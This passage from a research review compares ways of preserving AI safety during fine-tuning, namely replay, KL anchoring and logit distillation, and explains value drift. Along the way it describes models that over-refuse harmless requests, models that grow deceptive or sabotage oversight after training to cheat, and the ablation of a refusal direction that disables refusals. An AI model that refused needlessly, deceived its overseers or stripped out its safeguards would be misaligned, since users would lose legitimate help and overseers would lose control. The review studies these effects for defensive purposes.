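| KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The objectives are indistinguishable on three of the four subjects. On mathematics, the KL penalty gave the highest attack success, which seems to conflict with the abstract's claim that it substantially reduces vulnerability. Both could be true, because the table averages over short and long training runs, while the abstract describes long ones. But if the KL penalty helps only after long training, and may do harm before that, the case for using it is weaker than the abstract implies.

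In the mathematics training, ORPO protected best against jailbreaks, but its model learned less. After the longest run, the model solved 60.0% of the problems and jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. ORPO's 0.6-point advantage in safety is small next to its 13.5-point disadvantage in mathematics. ORPO and DPO also had examples of unsafe answers to reject, which plain fine-tuning did not, so the comparison isn't purely between objectives.

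KL anchoring did better on personality. Agreement with the "Dark Triad" traits rose in long runs with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but did not change significantly with ORPO or the KL penalty. The KL result is surprising because the penalty weight was only 0.001, while in Elcock and colleagues' experiments a weight of 0.05 removed less than a tenth of the average drift. The two groups may have scaled the penalty differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues' printed formula subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward drift, but this is probably a misprint.

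### Why the rankings differ

Kaczér and colleagues applied KL anchoring to the task's own text, where the penalty directly opposes learning, while Azarbal and colleagues applied it to separate aligned examples. This difference explains much of why KL anchoring reduced learning more in Kaczér and colleagues' study.

A penalty on task text can leave learning intact without helping to preserve what the model already had. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an attempt to give models hidden biases without damaging their other abilities. Adding a KL penalty on the training answers made no measurable difference to those abilities. If anything, the biases took hold more often with the penalty, with age bias appearing in 3 of 12 training configurations, compared with 1 of 12 without it.

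The two studies also used different kinds of replay data, in similar amounts. Five percent of Kaczér and colleagues' training set is about 270 examples, and Azarbal and colleagues used 300. But Azarbal and colleagues' examples came from a preference dataset, where some of the preferred answers were better than the alternative but still not good. When they mixed in a more varied safety dataset instead, general alignment improved. Unrelated chat data can also be a poor choice. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding it to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly at best. Tagade and colleagues likewise got better results from self-descriptions than from ordinary benign instructions.

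A commenter on *Selective Generalization* asked why a KL penalty on the replayed answers gave such different results from replay. If the model had written those answers itself, the commenter reasoned, the penalty should act much like more replay. One of the researchers replied that the model hadn't written them. Replay was therefore teaching the model the patterns of that particular dataset, while the penalty kept it close to its own previous behaviour.

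Kaczér and colleagues' results only partly support this explanation. Replay with self-written answers protected against misalignment about as well as random replay, but it improved coherence, especially in the 32B model, where incoherent answers fell from 7.4% to 1.8%. Who wrote the answers may matter more when the original answers are poor, as they were in Azarbal and colleagues' work.

KL anchoring may also work better than replay when there are few examples, for a reason unrelated to authorship. Replay loss is lowest when the model gives the stored answers with certainty, so replay encourages memorising them. A KL penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the reference model's, including those for answers that weren't stored. Azarbal and colleagues saw their model overfit the mixed-in examples.

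Tuning alone can change which method works better. On the legal data, replaying random examples at a 1% share left 12.4% of the 7B model's general answers misaligned, much worse than KL anchoring at a weight of 0.1. At a 20% share, replay left only 0.7% misaligned, better than the same KL anchoring. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) reports a similar reversal in how well a model retains knowledge during reinforcement learning on mathematics. On a science quiz, mixing in 0.5% or more of earlier training data beat every KL penalty tested, but mixing in 0.2% did slightly worse than the weakest penalty.

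Finally, the studies counted misalignment differently. Kaczér and colleagues counted answers that scored below the usual cut-off of 30 out of 100, while Azarbal and colleagues used 80 because the original model never scored lower. A callous answer that scored 60 would count as misaligned only in the second study. If replay removes the worst answers but leaves many mildly bad ones, it would look effective with a cut-off of 30 and ineffective with a cut-off of 80, even if the models were identical.

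Text length also affects the results. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* investigates this disagreement over replay in the same two Qwen models and finds that no single property of the replayed data explains it. Much of the difference came from the test, because longer questions gave substantially different rates of misalignment. Rewriting benign data so that it produced activations in a particular region made replay more effective in both models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers. *Conditional misalignment* points out that replay can also hide misalignment from tests that don't resemble the training data.

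### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would use one model, one task dataset and one set of a few hundred prompts about values. It would compare four kinds of protection:

- replay of those prompts with another writer's answers
- replay of the same prompts with answers from the reference model
- a KL penalty on the same prompts and the reference model's answers
- a KL penalty on the task's own text

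Researchers would train each version at several strengths, with several runs per strength, and compare versions that had learned the task equally well. Otherwise, a method can look better only because its setting was more cautious. The task data should include both harmless and harmful examples, and the tests should cover honesty and open-ended advice as well as refusals. The tests should also use questions of different lengths and report the full distribution of scores instead of a single cut-off.

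If replaying the reference model's answers worked as well as the KL penalty on the same prompts, the advantage that Azarbal and colleagues found would come from using answers the reference model wrote, and a customer could get it through any fine-tuning service that accepts data. If the KL penalty preserved values better, the extra information in the reference model's full probabilities would justify changing the loss function. If the penalty on separate prompts preserved more than the penalty on task text at the same level of learning, the failure on exchanged symbols would come from where Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty, not from KL anchoring itself. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separate replay from logit distillation in much this way, but they study refusals, so the comparison still needs to be done for other values.

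## Whether to keep the model as it was or teach it how to behave

A developer protecting a model during later training may want it to behave as it did before, or to behave well regardless of what it did before. These aims coincide only if the old model already behaved well. KL anchoring and logit distillation serve the first aim, because their targets come from the old model. Supervised replay serves the second, because its targets are answers that somebody chose.

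Many starting models do not behave well enough to be worth keeping as they were. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe replies to harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts for testing both, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless requests but answered 29.7% of the harmful ones unsafely. Llama-3-8B had the opposite fault, refusing 11.1% of the harmless requests and answering 0.3% of the harmful ones unsafely. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, and the Indian model Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.7% and 11.7%). Across all the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated, so a developer has to measure both before deciding whether to keep the old behaviour.

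### One buffer and two training signals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two aims using the same stored examples for each. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: writing Python code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and the researchers merged each LoRA add-on into the model before starting the next task.

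During every task they mixed in the same 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X),Y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(f_\theta(X_r),Z_r\big)$$

where CE is the ordinary training loss, MSE is the mean squared difference and f_θ gives the model's logits. X and Y are the task's prompts and answers, X_r and Y_r are the stored ones, and Z_r is the original model's logits on the stored answers. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four conditions: neither signal, supervised replay (β = 1), logit distillation (α = 1) and both.

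The researchers stored only harmful prompts that the original model had refused and harmless prompts that it had answered. Distillation and replay therefore both favour the same choice, refusing or answering, on each stored prompt. But the distillation loss starts at about zero, while replay keeps pushing the probability of the stored responses towards 1. Replay can therefore make the model much more likely to refuse, even on prompts that it already refused.

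The table shows percentages after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Harmful compliance is the attack success rate on 240 plain requests from HarmBench. The last two columns show over-refusal on XSTest and on a harder subset of OR-Bench, which both consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Model and added signal | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
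|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, neither | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral, logit distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama, before training | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama, neither | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, logit distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
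| Llama, both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

On Mistral, distillation prevented the damage from training but left most of the model's original harmful compliance, so it still carried out nearly half of the harmful requests. Supervised replay almost eliminated harmful compliance, but the model then refused two-thirds of the hard harmless prompts. Three other sets of harmful requests showed the same pattern. On AdvBench, for example, compliance was 35.8% before training, 30.3% with distillation and zero with replay.

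Llama's main fault at the start was over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning happened to remove most of it but made the model less safe, while distillation preserved both the safety and the over-refusal. When the researchers applied Safe LoRA to the Llama models after ordinary fine-tuning, harmful compliance fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, and refusal of the hard harmless prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. Both rates moved part of the way back towards the original model's.

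The task scores did not reflect these differences. Mistral's code score rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions, so a customer who checked only the code would not have noticed that one version refused far more harmless requests.

The contrast between the two signals also held across three random seeds for one task order, and in a smaller test on Gemma-2-9B. To check that the extra examples hadn't changed the results merely by altering the training batches, the researchers also included them with both safety losses switched off. Average harmful compliance then differed from ordinary fine-tuning by at most 3.3 points. The experiments covered only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained with LoRA, so full fine-tuning or a larger model might give a different balance.

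### Using both signals

The effects of the two signals don't simply add up. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured this by comparing what replay does with and without distillation. For harmful compliance on Mistral,

$$(7.1 - 46.7) - (1.0 - 69.6) = +29.0 \text{ points}$$

so replay reduced compliance by 29 points less when distillation was already present. Most of this gap was unavoidable. Subtracting both separate reductions from 69.6% would give a compliance rate of −21.9%, which is impossible.

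With replay and distillation together, Mistral refused 17.3% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 28.0% with replay alone and the 33.1% predicted by adding their separate effects. Distillation probably keeps replay from making the model much more certain of refusing than it was before. However, Mistral's rate of harmful compliance was 6.1 percentage points higher than with replay alone. On Llama, over-refusal on XSTest fell by more than half with almost no loss of safety.

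The combined loss comes from image classification, where *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) usually got its best results by replaying both labels and logits. With 500 stored images, a network that learned ten kinds of object in five stages reached 57.7% accuracy by replaying labels, 70.5% by replaying logits and 72.7% with both. Learning a photograph's label firmly does little harm because the label is correct. But a refusal that is correct for a stored prompt is wrong for a harmless prompt that resembles it, which may be why training on the supplied answers does harm here that it didn't do with images.

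### Task order

Ordinary fine-tuning raised harmful compliance to an average of 68.7% in Mistral and 33.5% in Llama across all six task orders. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% and was highest when the science questions came last. When they came first, its rate had risen to only 10.4% by the end of that task. A provider who tests a customer's dataset on a fresh model may underestimate the damage it would do to one that has already been fine-tuned.

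Harmful compliance also rose by 17.5 points in Mistral and 22.9 in Llama when the models trained on three successive batches of code instead of three different tasks. With both safety signals, harmful compliance ended below its starting level in every order of the three tasks, averaging 7.4% in Mistral and 1.1% in Llama.

### Whether teaching has to cause over-refusal

Some over-refusal may come from the choice of examples rather than from supervised replay itself. The buffer's 350 harmful requests are plainly worded, while its 150 harmless ones are worded like jailbreaks. A model could fit these examples by answering elaborate prompts and refusing plain ones that sound dangerous. Most of the harmless test prompts are plain and sound dangerous, so such a model would refuse many of them.

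*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation, arguing that refusal training teaches a model to refuse when it sees harmless phrases that happen to appear in the harmful training prompts. Adding everyday instructions from Alpaca still left strong over-refusal, presumably because those instructions rarely contain the phrases. Adding harmless requests written around the phrases reduced over-refusal with far fewer examples.

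Ruellan and Benavides-Prado changed only the proportions, using 250 examples of each kind, and tested this on Mistral with both signals and two task orders. In one order, over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, and harmful compliance rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. Over-refusal was still far above the original 13.0%, so a better ratio alone doesn't solve the problem.

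The wording of the answers also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical safety answer into a refusal statement and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. The refusal statement is much the same for every request, so a model can learn it without learning how requests differ.

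Without such measures, safety and over-refusal usually rise together. Zhang and colleagues found this when they added more and more safety data to mathematics training for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. In an extreme case from *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), models trained only on refusals reached an attack success rate of zero but no longer refused selectively.

### The refusal direction and safe behaviour

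Du and colleagues suggest that a model loses its refusals because its refusal direction rotates. If so, the objective that best preserves that direction should also give the safest model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recomputed the direction after each task and measured its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means the direction has not rotated and 0 means it is at right angles to the original.

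They also tested whether each trained model still depended on its own current direction r̂. To do this, they removed that component from every activation x while the model answered:

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

They then counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 harmful prompts that they had not used to compute the direction.

| Model and added signal | Cosine with original direction | Harmful compliance (%) | Refusals lost on removal (%) |
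|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 1.000 | 52.1 | 42 |
| Mistral, neither | 0.737 | 69.6 | −29 |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0 | 19 |
| Mistral, logit distillation | 0.976 | 46.7 | 32 |
| Mistral, both | 0.960 | 7.1 | 30 |
| Llama, before training | 1.000 | 5.8 | 69 |
| Llama, neither | 0.891 | 38.3 | 65 |
| Llama, supervised replay | 0.827 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Llama, logit distillation | 0.995 | 4.9 | 71 |
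| Llama, both | 0.992 | 1.4 | 54 |

The negative figure means that Mistral refused more often with the direction removed, though after ordinary fine-tuning it refused only 15% of these prompts to begin with.

Ordinary fine-tuning and supervised replay rotated Mistral's direction by almost the same angle, about 43° and 44°, but the model complied with 69.6% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0% after supervised replay. The cosine measures how far the direction rotated but not which way. Behaviour can also change a great deal while the direction barely moves. The direction rotated by about 13° with distillation alone and about 16° with both signals, but harmful compliance was 46.7% with distillation alone and 7.1% with both.

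The removal test on Llama is harder to explain. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing this one direction effectively disables refusal. In the Llama test, removing it eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after supervised replay. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that this doesn't prove refusal now depends on several directions, because they tested only one layer and a different direction or layer might still account for the refusals.

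One possible cause is the variety of the supplied answers. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different first tokens. When the versions were matched at refusing about 60% of the questions, more refusals survived the removal of a single direction in those trained on more varied openings. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the activations for all the prompts in much the same direction, while varied openings spread the change over several directions. Labunets also found that WildJailbreak's answers have more varied openings than the model's own. WildJailbreak supplied the answers in the Llama experiment, so their variety may have spread the change there too, but nobody has tested this.

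*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies a direction, distinct from the refusal direction, that tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful. Steering along it can make the model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make the model refuse without changing whether it treats the instruction as harmful. A penalty that protects only the refusal direction could therefore leave the harmfulness direction unprotected. *HARC* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the model to keep the two directions linked.

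Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests and of questions too vague to answer. Many were far apart, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. But steering along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Strengthening a refusal direction therefore seems to make a model refuse more without making it better at choosing what to refuse.

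There is also evidence that models stay safer when their internal directions change less. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a defence called SafeHold on models fine-tuned on harmful coding data. Without it, the harmfulness direction rotated by an average of 54.4°, and the probability of starting a reply with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. With SafeHold, the rotation was 20.4° and the probability was 0.34–0.77. This is compatible with the Mistral results if preserving these directions helps keep the old behaviour. SafeHold was meant to restore refusals the models originally had, whereas supervised replay made Mistral refuse requests it had previously carried out.

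Methods that guard one direction, such as ProCon, are therefore best suited to models that already refuse well. A model like Mistral could keep its direction perfectly and still carry out half of all harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* protects more of the internal structure behind refusal than a single direction, but it is also meant to preserve existing refusals. The best version of ProCon also trains on safety examples, so it teaches refusal too. A developer can track the direction to detect changes inside the model, but still needs to test what the model does.

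### Choosing between the two aims

The choice depends on the starting model and on how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a harmful answer. On Mistral, supervised replay gives 45.7 fewer harmful answers per hundred harmful requests than distillation. Going by XSTest, it also gives 20.1 more wrong refusals per hundred harmless requests that look harmful. If a service receives equal numbers of both kinds of request, replay is the better choice unless a wrong refusal is more than 2.3 times as bad as a harmful answer.

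On Llama, replay prevents 3.7 harmful answers but adds 20.4 wrong refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 5.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That may well be true for answers about weapons but not for mild insults. The choice of test also matters. On OR-Bench-hard, replay adds 48.3 wrong refusals on Mistral but only 2.3 on Llama, which already refuses most of those prompts. Distillation looks better on either model if harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones, as they do in most services.

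A developer can also correct the model first and then preserve the corrected version. Alssum and colleagues did this by giving their models safety training before using them as the reference for distillation. For a version of Mistral-7B prepared this way, the attack success rate was 7.1% after fine-tuning with distillation and 83.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used much the same objective on a Mistral model without that preparation, and the attack success rate was 46.7%. The tests and training data differ, so the gap between 7.1% and 46.7% doesn't precisely measure the benefit, but it suggests that the quality of the reference model matters a great deal. This approach suits a provider that controls the model before its customers fine-tune it. A customer who downloads a finished model with a known fault may have to correct it while fine-tuning it.

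The model itself can supply the corrected targets. In the self-distillation that Fu and colleagues used, the teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an extra instruction. To choose an instruction for harmful prompts, they measure how often it turns an unsafe reply from the copy into a safe one. This rate ranged from 9% to 78% among the instructions they compared in training. In all three models, instructions with higher rates led to fewer harmful replies after training, with no increase in over-refusal.

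This works only if the model already has some ability to refuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their self-generated safety data has the same requirement, as does *SafeSteer* (2026), which uses a copy of the model steered towards refusal as the teacher. All three methods are for making a model safer, and the studies did not add them to training on a customer's task.

The case for preserving the old model is stronger for values that are hard to write down. A developer can usually say which requests a model should refuse, but it is much harder to write the right answer to every question that might call for honesty or compassion. Anchoring avoids that work, but Elcock and colleagues found that it also holds back improvements.

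Refusal is only one safe way to respond to a harmful request. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models trained on Alpaca often complied with a request but gave a safe reply. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmful replies became less common between the first and fifth passes through the data, while compliance generally rose. Supplied answers could also teach this kind of reply, for example by explaining how a common scam works without writing the scam message. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado paired all their harmful examples with refusals, so their experiment shows the downside of teaching a model to refuse. Teaching it to answer safely may have a smaller downside.

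## Why values drift, and what each explanation predicts

The cause of value drift affects which added objective should work, which examples it needs and where to apply it, though a developer can add any of these objectives without knowing why training on mathematics problems weakens refusals. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations. Some deal mainly with the loss of refusals after harmless training and others with the broad misalignment that follows training on bad data in a narrow domain, so they don't all compete.

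### Interference between gradients

The simplest explanation is that the task and safety gradients conflict: their dot product is negative, so learning the task makes safe answers less probable. Replay is meant to offset this conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative dot product in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps.

If interference is the cause, the remedy is to replay examples whose gradients oppose the task's, or to remove the conflicting part of the update. A-GEM always corrects the task gradient. *NeuronGuard* chooses at random which of the two gradients to correct, so that it doesn't consistently favor one objective. Interference also explains why replaying prompts the model already refuses helps little, and why training on text the model wrote itself causes less forgetting, since the gradients of that text start out small.

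It also predicts that harmless examples will do little damage if their gradients don't conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict according to each of two published rankings. One ranking compares an example's gradient with the gradient of openly harmful examples. They also tested two copies of the model given extra safety training. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples, in percent. Before this fine-tuning, the rate was 6.2% for the original model and zero for the other two.

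| Model | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding examples that conflict with safety helped in five of the six comparisons, but the rate never fell below 52%. Conflict therefore seems to worsen the damage without being necessary for it. The test isn't quite decisive, because an example ranked before training as not conflicting with safety may conflict with it a few updates later.

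Interference can explain why drift continues, but it doesn't explain very well how drift begins. If a model already assigns safe answers about as high a probability as it can, the safety gradient is close to zero, so its dot product with the task gradient is also close to zero, whichever way the task gradient points.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply. In their tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the pretrained version, which had no safety training, begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The pretrained model had already learned that text which starts as a refusal usually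 continues as one, so safety training only has to make such openings likely.

The usual training methods do nothing to discourage this shortcut. People who write example answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalises the argument with a theorem that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation mainly change the early tokens and leave later ones close to the pretrained model's.

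Harmful fine-tuning also does its damage at the first few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at those tokens. Attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that training on harmless examples also leaves the model able to recognise harm. After 100 such examples had damaged one model, making it begin its replies with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no change to the weights. In another model, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. They also converted the activations at each layer into token scores. Scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but those for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher.

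In a further test, they copied the final layer's activation for the first token of the reply from the aligned model into the damaged one. This restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal words had led. But the model's output depends almost directly on that activation, so copying it was bound to restore most of the output. The result is therefore weaker evidence about where the damage lies than it seems.

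*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) studied longer answers by inserting the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply partway through a harmful answer and examining the activations there. The activations distinguished harmful content from harmless more clearly when the tokens came later in the answer, so the model evidently has the information it needs to stop but doesn't use it.

If this account is right, the best objective is either a KL penalty concentrated on the first tokens or safety training that reaches deeper into the answer before the customer's training starts. Constrained SFT, which uses such a penalty, did poorly in the PACT tests, where a tenth of the data was harmful. To make safety training reach deeper, Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages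 instead. Its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe answers, averaged over tokens 20 to 100, rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Shallow safety therefore seems to result from common training recipes, which developers could change.

The explanation accounts well for the loss of refusals but for almost nothing else. When a model trained on insecure code suggests hiring a hitman, it is answering a question that no aligned model would refuse, so there was no opening refusal for the training to remove.

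### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that later training lets a model spring back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity and derive it by treating a language model as a compression program. A model that assigns a text probability p can be used to encode that text in about −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is equivalent to learning to compress it.

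Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the data for later fine-tuning. The derivation assumes that the model fits all three together, so its probability for any response is an average weighted by the size of each dataset:

$$p = \frac{|D_1|\,p_1 + |D_2|\,p_2 + |D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1| + |D_2| + |D_3|}$$

Let k be the size of the pretraining data relative to the alignment data, which is very large, and l the size of the new data relative to the alignment data, which is small. With some assumptions about how probability is spread over responses, their theorem is

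$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses D₁ and D₂, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new data changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

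Intuitively, pretraining data dominates the average, so the model already fits that data nearly as well as possible, and a small shift barely worsens the fit. The model is much further from the best fit for the alignment data, so the same shift has a larger effect on how well it fits that data.

This explains why alignment should be sensitive to new data, but not why the model should move back towards pretraining. Suppose a model can only comply with a harmful request or refuse it. In the pretraining data 90% of replies comply, in the alignment data 90% refuse, and there is 100 times as much pretraining data. A model that matches the weighted average of the two then refuses only 10.8% of the time. Real aligned models refuse far more often, because they are trained on the alignment data last and the formula ignores order. Adding neutral data, half of it refusals, in the same amount as the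 alignment data raises the refusal rate slightly, to 11.2%. The fit to the alignment data changes about 80 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data, as the theorem would suggest, but it improves, so the model doesn't move back towards pretraining.

The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and had each one write responses. They then trained later checkpoints on text from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on text from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but one was only 0.2320 against 0.2327. The loss might also have been lower only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

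The second experiment is more convincing. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the initial training started out better but declined faster, and the decline later levelled off. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. It also appeared when the models were trained on negative reviews first, so whatever causes it can undo bad behaviour as well as good.

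Models given more of the good training ended up worse than the others after the bad training. This fits the spring comparison badly, because if models returned to a resting position as a spring does, they should all have ended up in about the same place.

Elasticity implies that large amounts of aligned data, ideally starting in pretraining, should preserve values best, but the evidence on amounts is against this. Alssum and colleagues got almost as much protection from a much smaller replay buffer. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to return their models to a zero attack success rate after training on 100 harmless examples, and only 50 after training on 5,000. Ten examples could hardly outweigh all of pretraining if the relative sizes of the datasets decided the outcome.

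Later studies have looked for factors other than size. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the amount of reversion varies widely between individual examples and is greatest for those with large gradients. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a stronger rebound when the fine-tuning data is narrower. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) replaces the spring analogy with a persistent direction, set early in training, along which the model later reverts.

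### A general bad persona

Training on insecure code can lead a model to praise Nazis, which neither lost refusal openings nor a return to pretraining easily explains. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious, and that bad answers in one subject are easier to predict if such a character is giving them. Strengthening that character reduces the training loss but also strengthens its other traits. To give bad answers only in that subject, the model would also have to learn not to give them in others.

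To look for such characters, they used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's middle-layer activations into about 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation increased most after training on bad advice, and steered the model along each one. The feature with the strongest effect was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the models trained on bad advice suppressed their misaligned answers. Several other features with strong effects were linked to sarcasm.

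A small amount of bad data or a small change to the weights can bring out the persona. The toxic feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers didn't appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Turner and colleagues that induced misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Gentler training doesn't seem to make the model learn only the narrow habit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules tested on one model and dataset improved broad alignment while fitting the training data equally well.

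Training can also remove the persona while leaving some of the narrow habit. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code.

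They also repeated the bad training on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. After supervised training, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so losing refusals can't be the cause.

If a general persona is easier to learn than a narrow habit, the best added objective is one that penalizes the persona. A penalty or replay on unrelated prompts does this, because the persona changes the model's responses to those prompts and a narrow habit doesn't. Preventive steering supplies the persona from outside the weights, which reduces the pressure on them to learn it. Training that strengthens the assistant's character might help too. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, supports this by linking features of a helpful assistant to lower misalignment. Tagade and colleagues propose a similar idea, that bad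 data fragments the model's identity.

But there is probably more than one bad persona. In Wang and colleagues' tests, steering along the toxic feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering along a sarcasm feature did. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. A model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero for misalignment on the main test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly finds that misalignment spreads unevenly, and more readily to prompts whose underlying structure resembles that of the training prompts.

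The explanation also doesn't easily account for the effect of harmless data. Training on Alpaca weakens refusals, even though a malicious character is no better than the ordinary assistant at predicting Alpaca's answers.

### Curvature

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from a puzzle: training on harmless data often makes a model less safe, though it seems that it shouldn't. Removing a specific 3% of a model's weights can destroy its safety, while removing a random 3% has little effect, so safety seems to depend on relatively few directions in the space of weights. A random update would almost entirely miss them. If 1,000 directions matter in a model with 8 billion weights, only about one eight-millionth of a random update's squared length lies along them.

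They answer that an update can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. Suppose one weight affects only the task and another affects refusals, but raising both together helps the task slightly. Changing the refusal weight doesn't help the task at first, but it does once the task weight has moved, so training then begins to change the refusal weight too.

The formal argument has three conditions. Let θ* be the weights of the aligned model, F the Fisher information matrix for its safe answers, and P the projection onto the few directions in which F is large. The first condition is that these directions account for nearly all of F. To second order, the loss of safety from a change Δθ is then at least about

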